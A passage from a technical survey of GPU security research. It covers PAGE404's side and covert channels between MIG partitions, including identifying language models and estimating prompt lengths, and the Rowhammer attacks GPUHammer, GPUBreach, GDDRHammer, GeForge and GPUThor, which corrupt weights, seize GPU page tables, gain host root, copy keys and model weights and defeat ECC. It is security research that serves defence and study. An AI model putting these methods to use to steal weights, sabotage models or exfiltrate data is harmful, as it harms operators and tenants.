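The delay in the driver also leaks information. After the GPU's interrupt, the driver schedules the work, reads the notifications, decides where each page should go and starts the copy, in that order. The same code serves every tenant, and these steps share a work queue with page faults, so a batch of faults from one tenant can delay a page move for another. Some steps also need locks that programs may hold while allocating or freeing memory.

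The researchers measured the delay by counting how many more times the spy could read its page from host memory before the page moved. With nothing else running, the count was usually 20 to 30. In the second covert channel, the sender lengthens this delay by triggering page moves of its own. The channel carried about 8,100 bits a second with a 4% error rate, but only about half of the runs succeeded, because the two programs could not reliably control how busy the driver was.

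This leak suits spying better than the first because a victim can delay the driver just by starting GPU kernels or managing memory, even if it keeps no data on the host for the GPU to read. The driver's handling of pages also leaks other information. Lin and colleagues use a timing signal from page evictions to place page tables where they can attack them.

### What a spy could learn about a model

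The researchers tested both leaks as side channels by recording the spy's measurements while a known program ran in another partition, then training a classifier to recognise the program. With the evicted counters, they told ten CUDA workloads apart with about 94% accuracy. Because the counters track only GPU accesses to host memory, the researchers first had to change how the victim programs allocated memory so that their data would start out on the host. A model that fits entirely in GPU memory would leave little for this attack to detect.

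PAGE404 used the driver delays to identify 25 of NVIDIA's sample programs with nearly 94% accuracy, and 25 CPU benchmarks with up to 89% accuracy, even though the victim did not use the GPU in the CPU tests. The paper attributes the CPU result to a lock on a process's memory map, which the driver must read before it moves a page. If a thread is changing the map, the driver has to wait. But Linux gives each process its own map, and the spy and the victim are separate processes, so the lock explains how a program could delay its own page moves but not how it would delay another process's. The classifier may have detected contention for something else, such as CPU time.

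The researchers collected 100 recordings of about 48 seconds for each of 20 language models. Their classifiers identified the model with 92% to 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. All the models were small by current standards, and the largest size given in any of their names is 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on a GH200 at Lambda, a commercial cloud, with a different driver version. Accuracy fell to 72%, still far better than guessing.

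The second classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. A service that answers users all day usually loads its model once and leaves it running, so a spy that arrives later would miss the burst unless the service restarted or switched models. The experiment is more realistic for short jobs that load a model, use it and exit.

The researchers also estimated the length of a prompt and its answer together, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They used a single model, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and 20 short prompts. The prompts had between 8 and 18 tokens and the answers between 9 and 128, so nearly all the variation was in the answers. The spy detected when the victim's process started and when it shut down, and converted the time between them into tokens. Three features of the set-up probably made this easier than it would be against a commercial service:

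- The process shut down after each answer. A server that stays up would not give this signal.
- The model handled one request at a time. With a batch of several users' requests, the duration of the work would not belong to one conversation.
- Generation was slow. An answer of 128 tokens took about 40 seconds, or 0.3 seconds per token. An error of 4.6 tokens then corresponds to about 1.4 seconds, in which a faster server could produce dozens of tokens.

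The test also seems to have used new recordings of the same 20 prompts, whose lengths are easier to estimate than those of unfamiliar prompts. According to a review summary printed with the paper, stronger attacks, such as recovering a model's input or output, would have improved the paper, and the reviewers could not tell whether its existing attacks would work on other system architectures.

### How much data could get out

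An attacker's hidden code could send data out of a victim's workload through a covert channel. The amount depends on both the channel's speed and its error rate, because the sender must use some of its bits for error correction.

The usual way to estimate this is to treat the channel as a binary symmetric channel. This model assumes that every bit has the same chance *p* of flipping, that flips are independent of each other, and that no bits disappear or get added. The highest rate at which the channel can carry data reliably is then:

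capacity = speed × (1 − H(*p*)), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For the channel that uses one set of counters, *p* is 0.015 and H(*p*) is about 0.112:

8,500 × (1 − 0.112) ≈ 7,500 usable bits a second

At this rate, sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model (140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits) would take about 4.7 years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds, and a page of 3,000 characters about 3 seconds. An attacker could also send the text of a conversation much faster than its KV cache. The KV cache for one token of the Llama model described earlier is about 328 KB and would take almost six minutes, while the text of that token would take a few thousandths of a second.

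The same calculation gives these results for the other channels:

| What the programs share | Measured speed, bits a second | Error rate | Usable bits a second | Time to send 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another GPU's L2 cache, over NVLink | 31.6 million | 1.3% | 28 million | 11 hours |
| An NVLink connection | 70,590 | 4.78% | 51,000 | 8 months |
| The last-level TLB, across MIG | 31,000 | 0.2% | 30,000 | 1.2 years |
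| Access counters, one set, across MIG | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 | 4.7 years |
| Access counters, two sets, across MIG | 15,500 | About 5% | 11,000 | 3.2 years |
| The driver, across MIG | 8,100 | 4% | 6,100 | 5.8 years |

The second set of counters makes the channel 82% faster but raises the usable rate by only about 47%, because of the extra errors. The last row applies only to runs where the channel works.

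These capacities are probably too high, at least for *PAGE404* and *NVBleed*. Both papers measured errors by edit distance, which counts missing and extra bits as well as flipped ones. A missing bit is harder to correct than a flipped one because it shifts all the bits after it. Even at half the estimated rate, the *PAGE404* channel would be fast enough for keys and far too slow for large models, so the conclusion about it hardly changes. The cache channel, by contrast, could carry a whole model overnight, but Dutta and colleagues demonstrated it on much older GPUs and only between GPUs that could read each other's memory.

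### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. A year earlier, it had asked Gu and colleagues to withhold their findings about memory barriers for three months.

The first reason is fair for the side channels, which let attackers identify programs and estimate lengths but not recover text. But a sender can use the covert channels to transmit an exact copy of any small secret it can read, so the reason doesn't apply to them.

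The researchers dispute the second reason. They say the attacker and victim do not need to share a physical NVLink connection, because the contention can arise in the driver. They also expect contention between tenants on machines with several GH200s, but report no experiment on one.

NVIDIA may have meant something broader. On a GH200, NVLink also connects the CPU to the GPU, so tenants in two partitions of the same GH200 would presumably both depend on it. If different customers never share that link, they never share a GH200, and the attack has no victims. The researchers do not name any provider that rents partitions of one GH200 to different customers, whereas the TLB attack ran on a commercial service that rented out MIG partitions. But according to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, NVIDIA also advertises MIG as complete isolation enforced by hardware, and an operator who believed that would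 see no reason to keep different customers on separate machines.

### Possible defences and their costs

Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each MIG partition its own counters. This would probably require a new chip, so it would not help owners of existing GH200s. Each tenant would also have fewer counters. If seven partitions divided the 256 counters equally, each would get 36, enough to track 72 MB of host memory at a time instead of 512 MB. More pages would then lose their counters before they reached the threshold, and the GPU would have to keep reading them from the host. The researchers did not measure this effect.

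Separate counters would not prevent the delays in the driver. The driver would have to handle each partition's work separately, so that a burst of requests from one tenant could not delay another's. Reserving time for each tenant would waste time whenever a tenant had nothing to do.

Virtual GPUs with separate drivers are not an option on the GH200, and they might just move the delays to the manager on the host, which handles requests from all the virtual machines. Research on other NVIDIA GPUs gives some reason to expect this. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite *MIGraine*, a 2026 paper that found leaks through page faults between MIG partitions even when each tenant had a virtual GPU. Jin, Guo and Zhang built an attack on the TLBs of virtualised NVIDIA GPUs that lets one virtual machine spy on another.

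An operator could try to detect the spy instead. Some existing proposals look for contention in the GPU's performance counters, but MIG divides those counters between partitions, so these methods would probably miss a spy in another partition. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest monitoring all the partitions from the host, but have not tested this.

PAGE404 does not discuss turning off counter-driven migration. Turning it off should remove both signals, since the spy depends on seeing when its own pages move, but tenants whose models spill into host memory would lose the speed that migration provides. An operator could also give each customer a whole GH200, which would keep the spy out but give up the savings from sharing.

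## From a flipped bit to control of the machine: GPUHammer and GPUBreach

Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch by reading its own data very often. A side channel only lets a program observe. Researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer many times on the memory of ordinary processors before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bit flips on a separate graphics card. Those flips were used to ruin the answers of image-recognition models. Three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, became public in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). All three use a flipped bit to take control of the GPU's memory and then attack the host.

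### How reading one row changes another

Both host memory and a GPU's device memory are DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells, restoring the charge before the data is lost. The standard for GDDR6, the graphics memory on many NVIDIA cards, allows 32 milliseconds for a full round of refreshes. The RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, completes a round about every 23 milliseconds.

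Before reading from a row, the chip activates it by copying the whole row into a buffer. Each bank, a section of the chip with its own buffer, can have only one row open at a time. Activating a row causes cells in the neighbouring rows to lose a little charge. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Page tables do not prevent this, because they restrict which addresses a program can use, and this program uses only its own.

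The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed memory cells closer together. According to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, earlier studies measured about 139,000 for DDR3 memory and 10,000 for the newer DDR4. The weakest cell they found on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations.

Memory makers responded with a defence called target row refresh. The chip tracks the rows that a program activates most and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. But the tracker has room for only a few rows. An attacker can fill it with decoys by activating many rows in rotation, so that it misses the row that does the damage. On the A6000, the researchers saw no flips with 16 rows or fewer and consistent flips with 17 or more. They concluded that its tracker follows 16 rows in each bank.

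Decoys also cost the attacker time, because every activation of a decoy is one less for the row that matters. A GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to read from device memory, so a single thread that waits for each read can make about 77,000 activations before the next refresh. With 24 rows in rotation, each gets about 3,200:

23 ms ÷ 300 ns ≈ 77,000 activations; 77,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 3,200 per row

That is far below 12,300. But the memory can accept a new activation in the same bank every 45 nanoseconds, and a GPU can run many threads at once. The researchers had several threads issue reads in parallel, which raised the total to about 393,000 activations, or roughly 16,400 per row. The eight cells they flipped had thresholds between about 12,300 and 16,000. Cells that needed more than 16,400 activations would not have flipped, so a faster or better-aimed method would probably find more.

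### Eight flips on one card

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested three NVIDIA GPUs: the A6000, an A100 in a cloud, and an RTX 3080 in a laptop. NVIDIA does not publish which addresses share a bank, so they worked it out from timing. Two reads take longer when they need different rows of the same bank, because the chip has to close one row before it opens the other. They then hammered four banks on each GPU, which took 30 hours per bank.

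The A6000 produced eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four banks tested. Each flip changed a single bit, and no two were in the same row. The four banks hold 512 MB, about 1% of the card's memory, so a full search would find around 770 flips if the rest of the card behaved the same way.

The A100 and the RTX 3080 produced no bit flips, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The A100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips in layers, has its own error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to repair flipped ones. It could have repaired single flips before anyone saw them. The RTX 3080 has GDDR6 memory like the A6000, but its chips are different and may need more activations before a bit flips. The researchers also tried only one family of hammering patterns on each GPU.

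### What one flip does to a weight

The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the size of the number is:

(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

The weight 0.5 has a fraction of zero and an exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30:

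before: 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5
after: 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768

The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. This bit is normally 0 because weights in a neural network are usually smaller than 1. The enlarged weight produces a result that swamps the thousands of ordinary values the network adds to it. A flip in the lowest bit of the fraction, by contrast, turns 0.5 into about 0.5005.

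GPUHammer shows the same contrast in its tests of four bit flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and cut accuracy from between 57% and 80%, depending on the model, to about 0.1%, the same as guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Because weights start at every second byte, a given memory cell always holds the same bit of whichever weight is stored there, so an attacker who has picked a cell cannot choose between these outcomes.

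The 0.1% figures are the worst result in 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight on the weak cell. Eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the models' original accuracy on average. The same attack did little damage to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the flips fell on the top exponent bit.

The researchers used RAPIDS, a memory manager for GPU programs that reuses freed memory immediately, to get the victim's weights onto a weak cell. The attacker frees memory containing the weak cell, and the victim's program receives it. The researchers did not test this with CUDA's ordinary memory allocator, which waits longer before reusing memory. GPUHammer is therefore a way to sabotage a model in a particular set-up, and it gives the attacker no access to the model or its users' data. More careful changes to weights could have subtler effects than sabotage. *GPUBreach*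 cites PrisonBreak, which used at most 25 chosen flips to make language models ignore their safety training.

### Aiming at the page tables

GPUBreach uses the same card and much the same hammering method, but its target is the page tables in GPU memory. The attacker hammers a table that belongs to its own process. The physical address is the page number in an entry times the page size. With pages of 4 KB, a flip in bit *k* of the page number (counting from zero) moves the address by:

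2^*k* × 4 KB

Flipping bit 9 moves the address by 512 × 4 KB, or 2 MB. Lin, Yan and colleagues needed a move of at least that size because the driver groups page tables in 2 MB regions, and the altered entry has to point from one such region into another. In most of their experiments they flipped bit 12, which moves the address by 16 MB.

If the altered entry happens to point to a page that holds a page table, the attacker can write to that table as though it were ordinary data. It can then create entries of its own that lead to any page on the GPU. The attack gets there in three stages:

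1. It places a page table on a weak cell. The driver starts by keeping tables away from users' data, but when the first region is full it takes the next one from the memory that users' data also comes from. The attacker fills the first region by means of unified virtual memory, then watches for the delay that occurs when the driver has to move a page to the host to make room. That delay reveals when a new region is due, and the attacker frees the page with the weak cell just in time for the driver to use it.
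2. It flips the bit and looks at where the entry now leads. The attacker has written a different label in each of its own pages, so it notices when an address shows the wrong one. If the entry leads somewhere the attacker does not control, it shuffles its pages and tries again. This stage succeeded in 44% of 50 attempts.
3. It frees the page the entry now leads to and has the driver put another page table there.

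The whole sequence took 17 seconds on average, but the researchers first spent about 21 hours searching six banks for weak cells. They found 34 flips, of which nine (26%) were in a suitable position. Chance would give about 23%, because only 15 of the 64 bits in an entry are suitable. On a card with 48 GB, these are bits 9 to 23 of the page number, which move an address by at least 2 MB and still keep it within the card's memory.

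An attacker has to do this search on the card the victim uses, because the weak cells differ from card to card. Someone with an account on a shared workstation has plenty of time to do it. In a cloud, an attacker would need to keep or regain access to one particular card for hours, which a provider could make harder by moving customers between cards.

### Keys, weights and a single branch of code

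With access to all GPU memory, the researchers first targeted cryptographic keys in cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A key stays in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and copying the whole memory takes more than ten seconds, so the attacker had to know where in memory to look.

It found out with the help of a protection. NVIDIA's software overwrites freed memory with zeros, as a defence against leftover data should. The attacker filled the free memory with another value, let the victim run, and searched for pages that had turned to zero. About 100 pages remained as candidates, and the library tended to use the same ones each time. By copying these whenever the victim allocated memory, the attacker recovered the full private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, or 4.4%. That may seem low, but a victim who performs 100 exchanges, each with the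 same chance, would lose at least one key with a probability of about 99%:

1 − 0.956^100 ≈ 0.989

Language models are an easier target, because a server keeps the weights in memory for as long as it runs. Copying a model of about 16 GB took a minute and a half. Lin, Yan and colleagues then compared simple statistics of each layer, such as the average weight, with those of known models. For 11 versions of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families, the best match was always the right family, even when the model had been trained further. The margin was sometimes small. On a scale where 1 means identical, the Mistral models scored 1.00 against their own family and 0.94 against Llama 2. The researchers copied all the data needed to assemble a working model, but they did not assemble one.

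The third experiment changed a model's answers without changing its weights. GPU memory also holds the code of GPU kernels, including those in the cuBLAS library. The researchers looked for a single branch, an instruction that sends the program to another place in its code, whose removal would spoil the results without crashing the program. Changing branches at random did not find one in 1,000 attempts over 24 hours. A systematic search ruled out whole pages of code, then whole kernels. It narrowed 5,436 branches to 25 in less than two hours, and one of those 25 worked.

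Lin, Yan and colleagues had searched with one image-recognition model, AlexNet, but the altered branch also ruined four others. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to about 0.1%, as it had with GPUHammer, while running time changed by less than 7%. They call the attack stealthy because an operator who checks the weights against a known-good copy would find nothing wrong, and an ordinary user of the GPU has no way to inspect the code in its memory. The cause would be hard to find, but people would quickly notice a model that is right once in a thousand answers. An attacker would do more lasting harm with a change that affected only some inputs. The researchers did not look for such a change or test this attack on language models.

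### From the GPU to the host

The next step is the most serious because it extends the attack from the GPU to the host. An attacker who can write page-table entries can also set the two bits that mark a page as host memory, then use the GPU to read or write the host's memory by DMA. If the host's IOMMU is off, the attacker can access all of that memory.

Lin, Yan and colleagues assumed that the IOMMU was on, as NVIDIA and AMD recommend. The GPU could then reach only the buffers it uses to communicate with the driver. Normally only privileged parts of the GPU, such as the GPU System Processor, write to those buffers, and the driver used the data in them without checking it.

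One buffer holds a queue of messages. A message can have several pieces and begins with their count. The driver copied that many pieces into a fixed-size buffer. When the attacker made the count too large, the copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote pointers (stored addresses) that the driver was about to use. The driver then wrote a small value chosen by the attacker to a location the attacker also chose in the operating-system kernel's memory. This write could change the record of which user the attacker's process belonged to, and the process became root.

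Linux randomises where the kernel keeps its data, so the attacker also has to find that location. The researchers assumed that the attacker could do so with other published side channels. The corrupted queue leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which an alert administrator might notice, but by then the attacker can run any program on the host with full rights. On a server where containers from several customers share the GPU, the attacker can control all of them. On a single-user workstation, any program with access to the GPU can take over the machine.

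This part of the attack would work for anyone who had gained control of GPU memory, with or without Rowhammer. The researchers confirmed it on driver versions 545 to 580 and on two more GPUs, including the L4 server card, by simulating bit flips that they could not produce there. They also read the driver's code by hand and found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without checking them. Some of these places had checks, but only for debugging, and the released driver left them out.

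### GDDRHammer and GeForge

GPUHammer and GPUBreach produced bit flips only on the A6000, and the conference reviewers of *GPUBreach* listed this among their concerns. Two other teams showed that the problem is more widespread. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards. They produced flips on 16 of the 17 A6000s but on none of the eight cards from the next generation, Ada. *GDDRHammer* reports that the Ada cards use a different type of memory, GDDR6X, but does not establish why that memory resisted.

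The team improved the attack mainly by hammering the rows on both sides of a target row. This disturbs the target more, and it reduced the number of activations needed from about 13,000 to 8,500. Neighbouring addresses on a GPU do not always map to neighbouring rows on the chip, so the researchers had to find the true neighbours by experiment. At first, hammering from both sides produced fewer flips, apparently because the tracker had two rows to detect instead of one. But the tracker does not monitor the whole interval between refreshes, and the method began to work once the researchers timed their reads accordingly.

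Hu and colleagues report an average of 129 flips per bank and call this a 64-fold increase, since GPUHammer had found two per bank. They also ran both methods on the same four banks of one card, which is a fairer comparison. Their method found 379 flips and GPUHammer's found 11, a 34-fold increase. At 379 flips per four banks, a full search of the card would find about 36,000. In six-hour tests that hammered six banks at once, the 16 vulnerable cards yielded between 1.2 and 20.5 flips an hour. An attacker who needs one flip in the right place might therefore find it within an hour on one card and need most of a day on another of the same model.

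In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They activated some rows more often than others. According to Tom's Hardware, they found 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an A6000.

GeForge also targets a different level of NVIDIA's page tables, the page directory, which stores the location of each table in the level below. A bit flip in the directory can make the GPU use a false page table that the attacker has written into their own memory. The attacker then controls a complete table at once and does not have to get the driver to place a real one in the right spot.

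Both attacks can read and write the host's memory, but only if the IOMMU is off. Wan and colleagues state this condition, but Tom's Hardware presented it as a strength, writing that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled". Many machines meet the condition because their BIOS settings, which configure a computer before its operating system starts, leave the IOMMU off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

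| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips reported | What it alters | Access to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Model weights | Not attempted |
| GPUBreach | One RTX A6000 | 34 in six banks | Page table | Root, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 129 per bank on average | Page table | All memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Page directory | All memory, with the IOMMU off |

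The teams searched different amounts of memory for different lengths of time, so their flip counts shouldn't be used to rank the results. The first usable flip matters more to an attacker than the total number of flips.

### Which machines are exposed

All four attacks require permission to run GPU code on the machine, which a remote user who can only send prompts to a chatbot does not have. They also require memory in which bits can be flipped, and so far that means GDDR6.

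Most large AI services run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use HBM, and none of these papers shows a bit flip in that memory. However, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite tests in which researchers attached HBM2 chips to special equipment and flipped bits after about 20,000 activations. None of these papers repeats that result through a GPU, where an attack has to deal with slower access and the memory's own error correction. In July 2025, NVIDIA published a security notice that, according to Lin, Yan and colleagues, treats Hopper and Blackwell, its recent data-centre generations, as possibly affected. *GPUThor*, a follow-up from September 2026, again targeted GDDR6 cards.

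ECC also has to be off. It is optional on GDDR6 cards, and switching it on takes up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar also measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning workloads. Many owners leave ECC off because of these losses. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers, which it does not name, that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. Every flip in the GPUHammer experiments affected a single bit, which ECC would have corrected, but *GPUThor* has since attacked cards with ECC on.

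Whether GPUBreach works also depends on how customers share the GPU. It works with time-slicing and MPS, but not when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because NVIDIA disables unified virtual memory in that arrangement. The GPUHammer paper argues that MIG prevents its attack, since each partition has its own memory banks and an attacker can't hammer a row next to another tenant's weights. But GPUBreach needs only a row next to the attacker's own page table, and the GPUBreach paper says it is unknown whether the attack works under MIG or confidential computing. MIG is mainly a feature of GPUs with HBM, so testing GPUBreach against it would first require bit flips in HBM.

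### Responses and possible repairs

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar reported GPUHammer to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025 and then to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose clouds might be affected. NVIDIA confirmed the problem, asked the researchers to hold back their code until 12 August, and was still looking for a fix when they wrote the paper. The GPUBreach team reported its attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to the same three cloud companies. NVIDIA said it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid a $600 bounty, which is low for an attack that ends with root access, and the paper does not explain the amount.

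Nobody can replace the memory chips on cards already sold, so fixes for those cards have to come from settings and software. The most valuable fix is probably to make the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. The driver would copy each message to memory the GPU can't reach, then check every length and position in the message before using it. This would stop GPUBreach from taking over the host through these driver flaws, even if bits kept flipping, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory.

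The driver could protect page tables by keeping them permanently apart from users' data, so that no attacker has a memory row next to one. PTHammer, an attack on ordinary processors, gets around this separation by making the hardware itself read the tables repeatedly. Lin, Yan and colleagues expect this to be harder on a GPU because its memory responds more slowly.

The driver could also stop giving programs small pages. An entry for a 4 KB page takes 8 bytes, so a program can fill a 2 MB region with entries by using 1 GB of memory. An entry for a 2 MB page takes 16 bytes, and filling the region then takes 256 GB:

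2 MB ÷ 8 bytes × 4 KB = 1 GB
2 MB ÷ 16 bytes × 2 MB = 256 GB

That is five times as much memory as an A6000 has, and the attack depends on filling a region. But programs that move data between host and GPU in small amounts would then face delays up to 256 times as long in the worst case.

The GPUHammer researchers found that a very large block of memory always landed in the same physical place, so a map of weak cells stayed valid after a restart. They also suggested that the driver place memory at random, which would force an attacker to search again each time. That defence now looks weaker, because Wan and colleagues have since developed a way to recognise physical pages during the attack from the pattern in which they share the GPU's L2 cache. An attacker who can do that could find known weak cells again even if the driver placed memory at random.

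Future GPUs could store a cryptographic check value with each page-table entry and reject entries that do not match. Future memory chips could count the activations of every row, so that decoy rows could no longer overwhelm the tracking. The GDDR6 standard already includes a simpler defence against Rowhammer, called refresh management. It counts activations for each bank and, when there are too many, blocks further ones until the memory has had time for extra refreshes. But these pauses depend on how heavily programs use the memory, and another program can time them. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues used refresh management to build new side-channel attacks on GPU memory.

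## When error correction is not enough: GPUThor

All of GPUHammer's flips affected single bits, and NVIDIA already offered a feature, ECC, that repairs single-bit errors. In July 2025 the company published a security notice urging customers to switch it on. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the company cautioned that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings." On workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10%. Tom's Hardware adds that some GPUs do not offer it. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer data-centre GPUs (Hopper and Blackwell) that have error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically.

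The advice was right for the attacks known at the time. But researchers had already defeated this kind of error correction on ordinary processors, in 2019 with DDR3 memory and in 2025 with DDR4. Sims reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC would only slow attacks like GDDRHammer, not stop them. In August 2026, the three University of Toronto researchers who developed GPUHammer and a colleague there published *GPUThor*, the first Rowhammer attack to succeed against a GPU with ECC switched on.

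### How a code repairs one flip and misreads three

ECC sets its extra bits, called check bits, according to fixed rules. If the bits break a rule when the hardware reads them back, at least one has changed. NVIDIA's GDDR6 workstation cards use a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SECDED) code.

A small code of this kind has eight positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, and positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 hold check bits. The hardware sets the check bits so that two rules hold:

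- The total number of 1s is even.
- If you write out in binary the numbers of those positions from 1 to 7 that hold a 1, each column contains an even number of 1s.

To store the data 1011, the hardware writes 0110 0110. The 1s are in positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, or 010, 011, 110 and 111 in binary. If these binary numbers are stacked, each column has an even number of 1s. When the hardware reads the word back, it checks the columns again and records 0 for each even count and 1 for each odd one. The resulting number is called the syndrome.

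| Positions that flip | Word the hardware reads | Number of 1s | Syndrome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110 0110 | 4, even | 000 | None |
| 5 | 0110 1110 | 5, odd | 101, or 5 | Flips position 5 back |
| 5 and 6 | 0110 1010 | 4, even | 011, or 3 | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0110 1000 | 3, odd | 100, or 4 | Flips position 4, which was correct |

After one flip, the syndrome is the position to repair. After two, the even number of 1s and the non-zero syndrome show that something is wrong but not where, because flips in positions 1 and 2, or 4 and 7, would give the same result as flips in 5 and 6. Three flips look exactly like one, so the hardware "repairs" position 4, produces 0111 1000, a valid word that contains the data 1100 instead of 1011, and records a successful correction.

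This happens because the code has a minimum distance of four, meaning that any two valid words differ in at least four positions. A word with one flipped bit is still closest to the original. A word with two flips can be halfway between two valid words, and a word with three can be one flip away from the wrong one.

### What NVIDIA's cards seem to use

NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, so the researchers inferred it from the A6000's behavior under attack. Earlier work suggested that the card stores 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. In some tests the hardware corrected two bit flips in the same 32 bytes, which a single SECDED code cannot do. The researchers concluded that the card protects each 16-byte half with its own byte of check bits.

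That would mean 8 check bits for 128 data bits, one fewer than a full SECDED code needs. The number of positions such a code can cover, including the check bits themselves, is at most:

2^(check bits − 1)

The small code, with 4 check bits and 8 positions, is exactly at this limit. With 8 check bits the limit is 128 positions, but the layout inferred for NVIDIA's code has 136. Either the inferred layout is incomplete, or the card treats some pairs of flips as single flips. In the second case, silent errors could be more common than the number of triple flips suggests. The researchers do not discuss this, and the one silent error they found with ECC on came from three flips.

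### Why uneven hammering flips more bits

Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the row that did the damage, so most activations were wasted on decoys. Attacks on ordinary processors had long activated the damaging row more often than the decoys, but this is harder on a GPU, which can merge several reads of the same row into one activation. The GPUThor team suspects that this merging defeated GeForge's attempt to hammer unevenly, since GeForge flipped hardly more bits per bank on the A6000 than GPUHammer had.

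The researchers worked out which reads the GPU does not merge. They also found that the memory's tracker seems to intervene far less often than earlier studies had assumed, which gives an attacker long stretches to concentrate on one row. Using both findings, they activated the damaging row up to 110,000 times between refreshes. GPUHammer had reached about 16,400, barely enough to flip the weakest cells.

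The researchers tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, they hammered four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank, using both the new method and GPUHammer's.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor's flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
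| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |

The figures in the original papers work out to 16 flips per GB for GPUHammer and 758 for GDDRHammer, both on an A6000. GPUThor reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, but that compares its own result on an A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. On the same card, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips as GPUHammer. Its A5000 result is close to the 550,000 flips per GB achieved by the best-known attack on ordinary DDR4 memory.

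With so many flips, an attacker can find a usable one quickly. The researchers repeated GPUBreach's takeover of GPU memory on the A6000 with ECC off. Including the search, it took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor. A cloud provider that moves customers between cards every few hours would disrupt the first attack but not the second.

### Why more flips defeat the code

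The code fails when two or more flips fall in the same 16 bytes. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 places with two flips and two places with three. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

These numbers are close to what chance would produce. If *n* flips fall at random among *N* chunks of 16 bytes, the expected number of chunks with two flips is about:

*n*² ÷ 2*N*

Each bank of the A5000 has about 4.2 million chunks and had 23,597 flips on average:

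23,597² ÷ (2 × 4.2 million) ≈ 66

The researchers found an average of 76.5. The formula squares the number of flips, so 100 times as many flips give 10,000 times as many double flips. At GPUHammer's rate of two flips per bank, the chance of finding a double flip anywhere on an A6000 would be roughly 1 in 11,000. ECC therefore seemed to solve the problem in 2025, although the code had no special strength against Rowhammer.

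### Crashing a protected card

The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that left ECC off and did not let customers switch it on, so they could not follow NVIDIA's advice.

The GPUThor researchers recorded 94 uncorrectable errors across four banks on the A6000 with ECC on. This works out to 23.5 per bank in about a day of hammering, or roughly one an hour. Press reports give a lower rate. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes 11 uncorrectable errors in one bank in a day, or one every two hours, and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) also reports one reset every two hours. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of the paper that covered only one bank. For the A5000, the researchers estimate one error every 20 minutes,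 projecting from its bit flips with ECC off.

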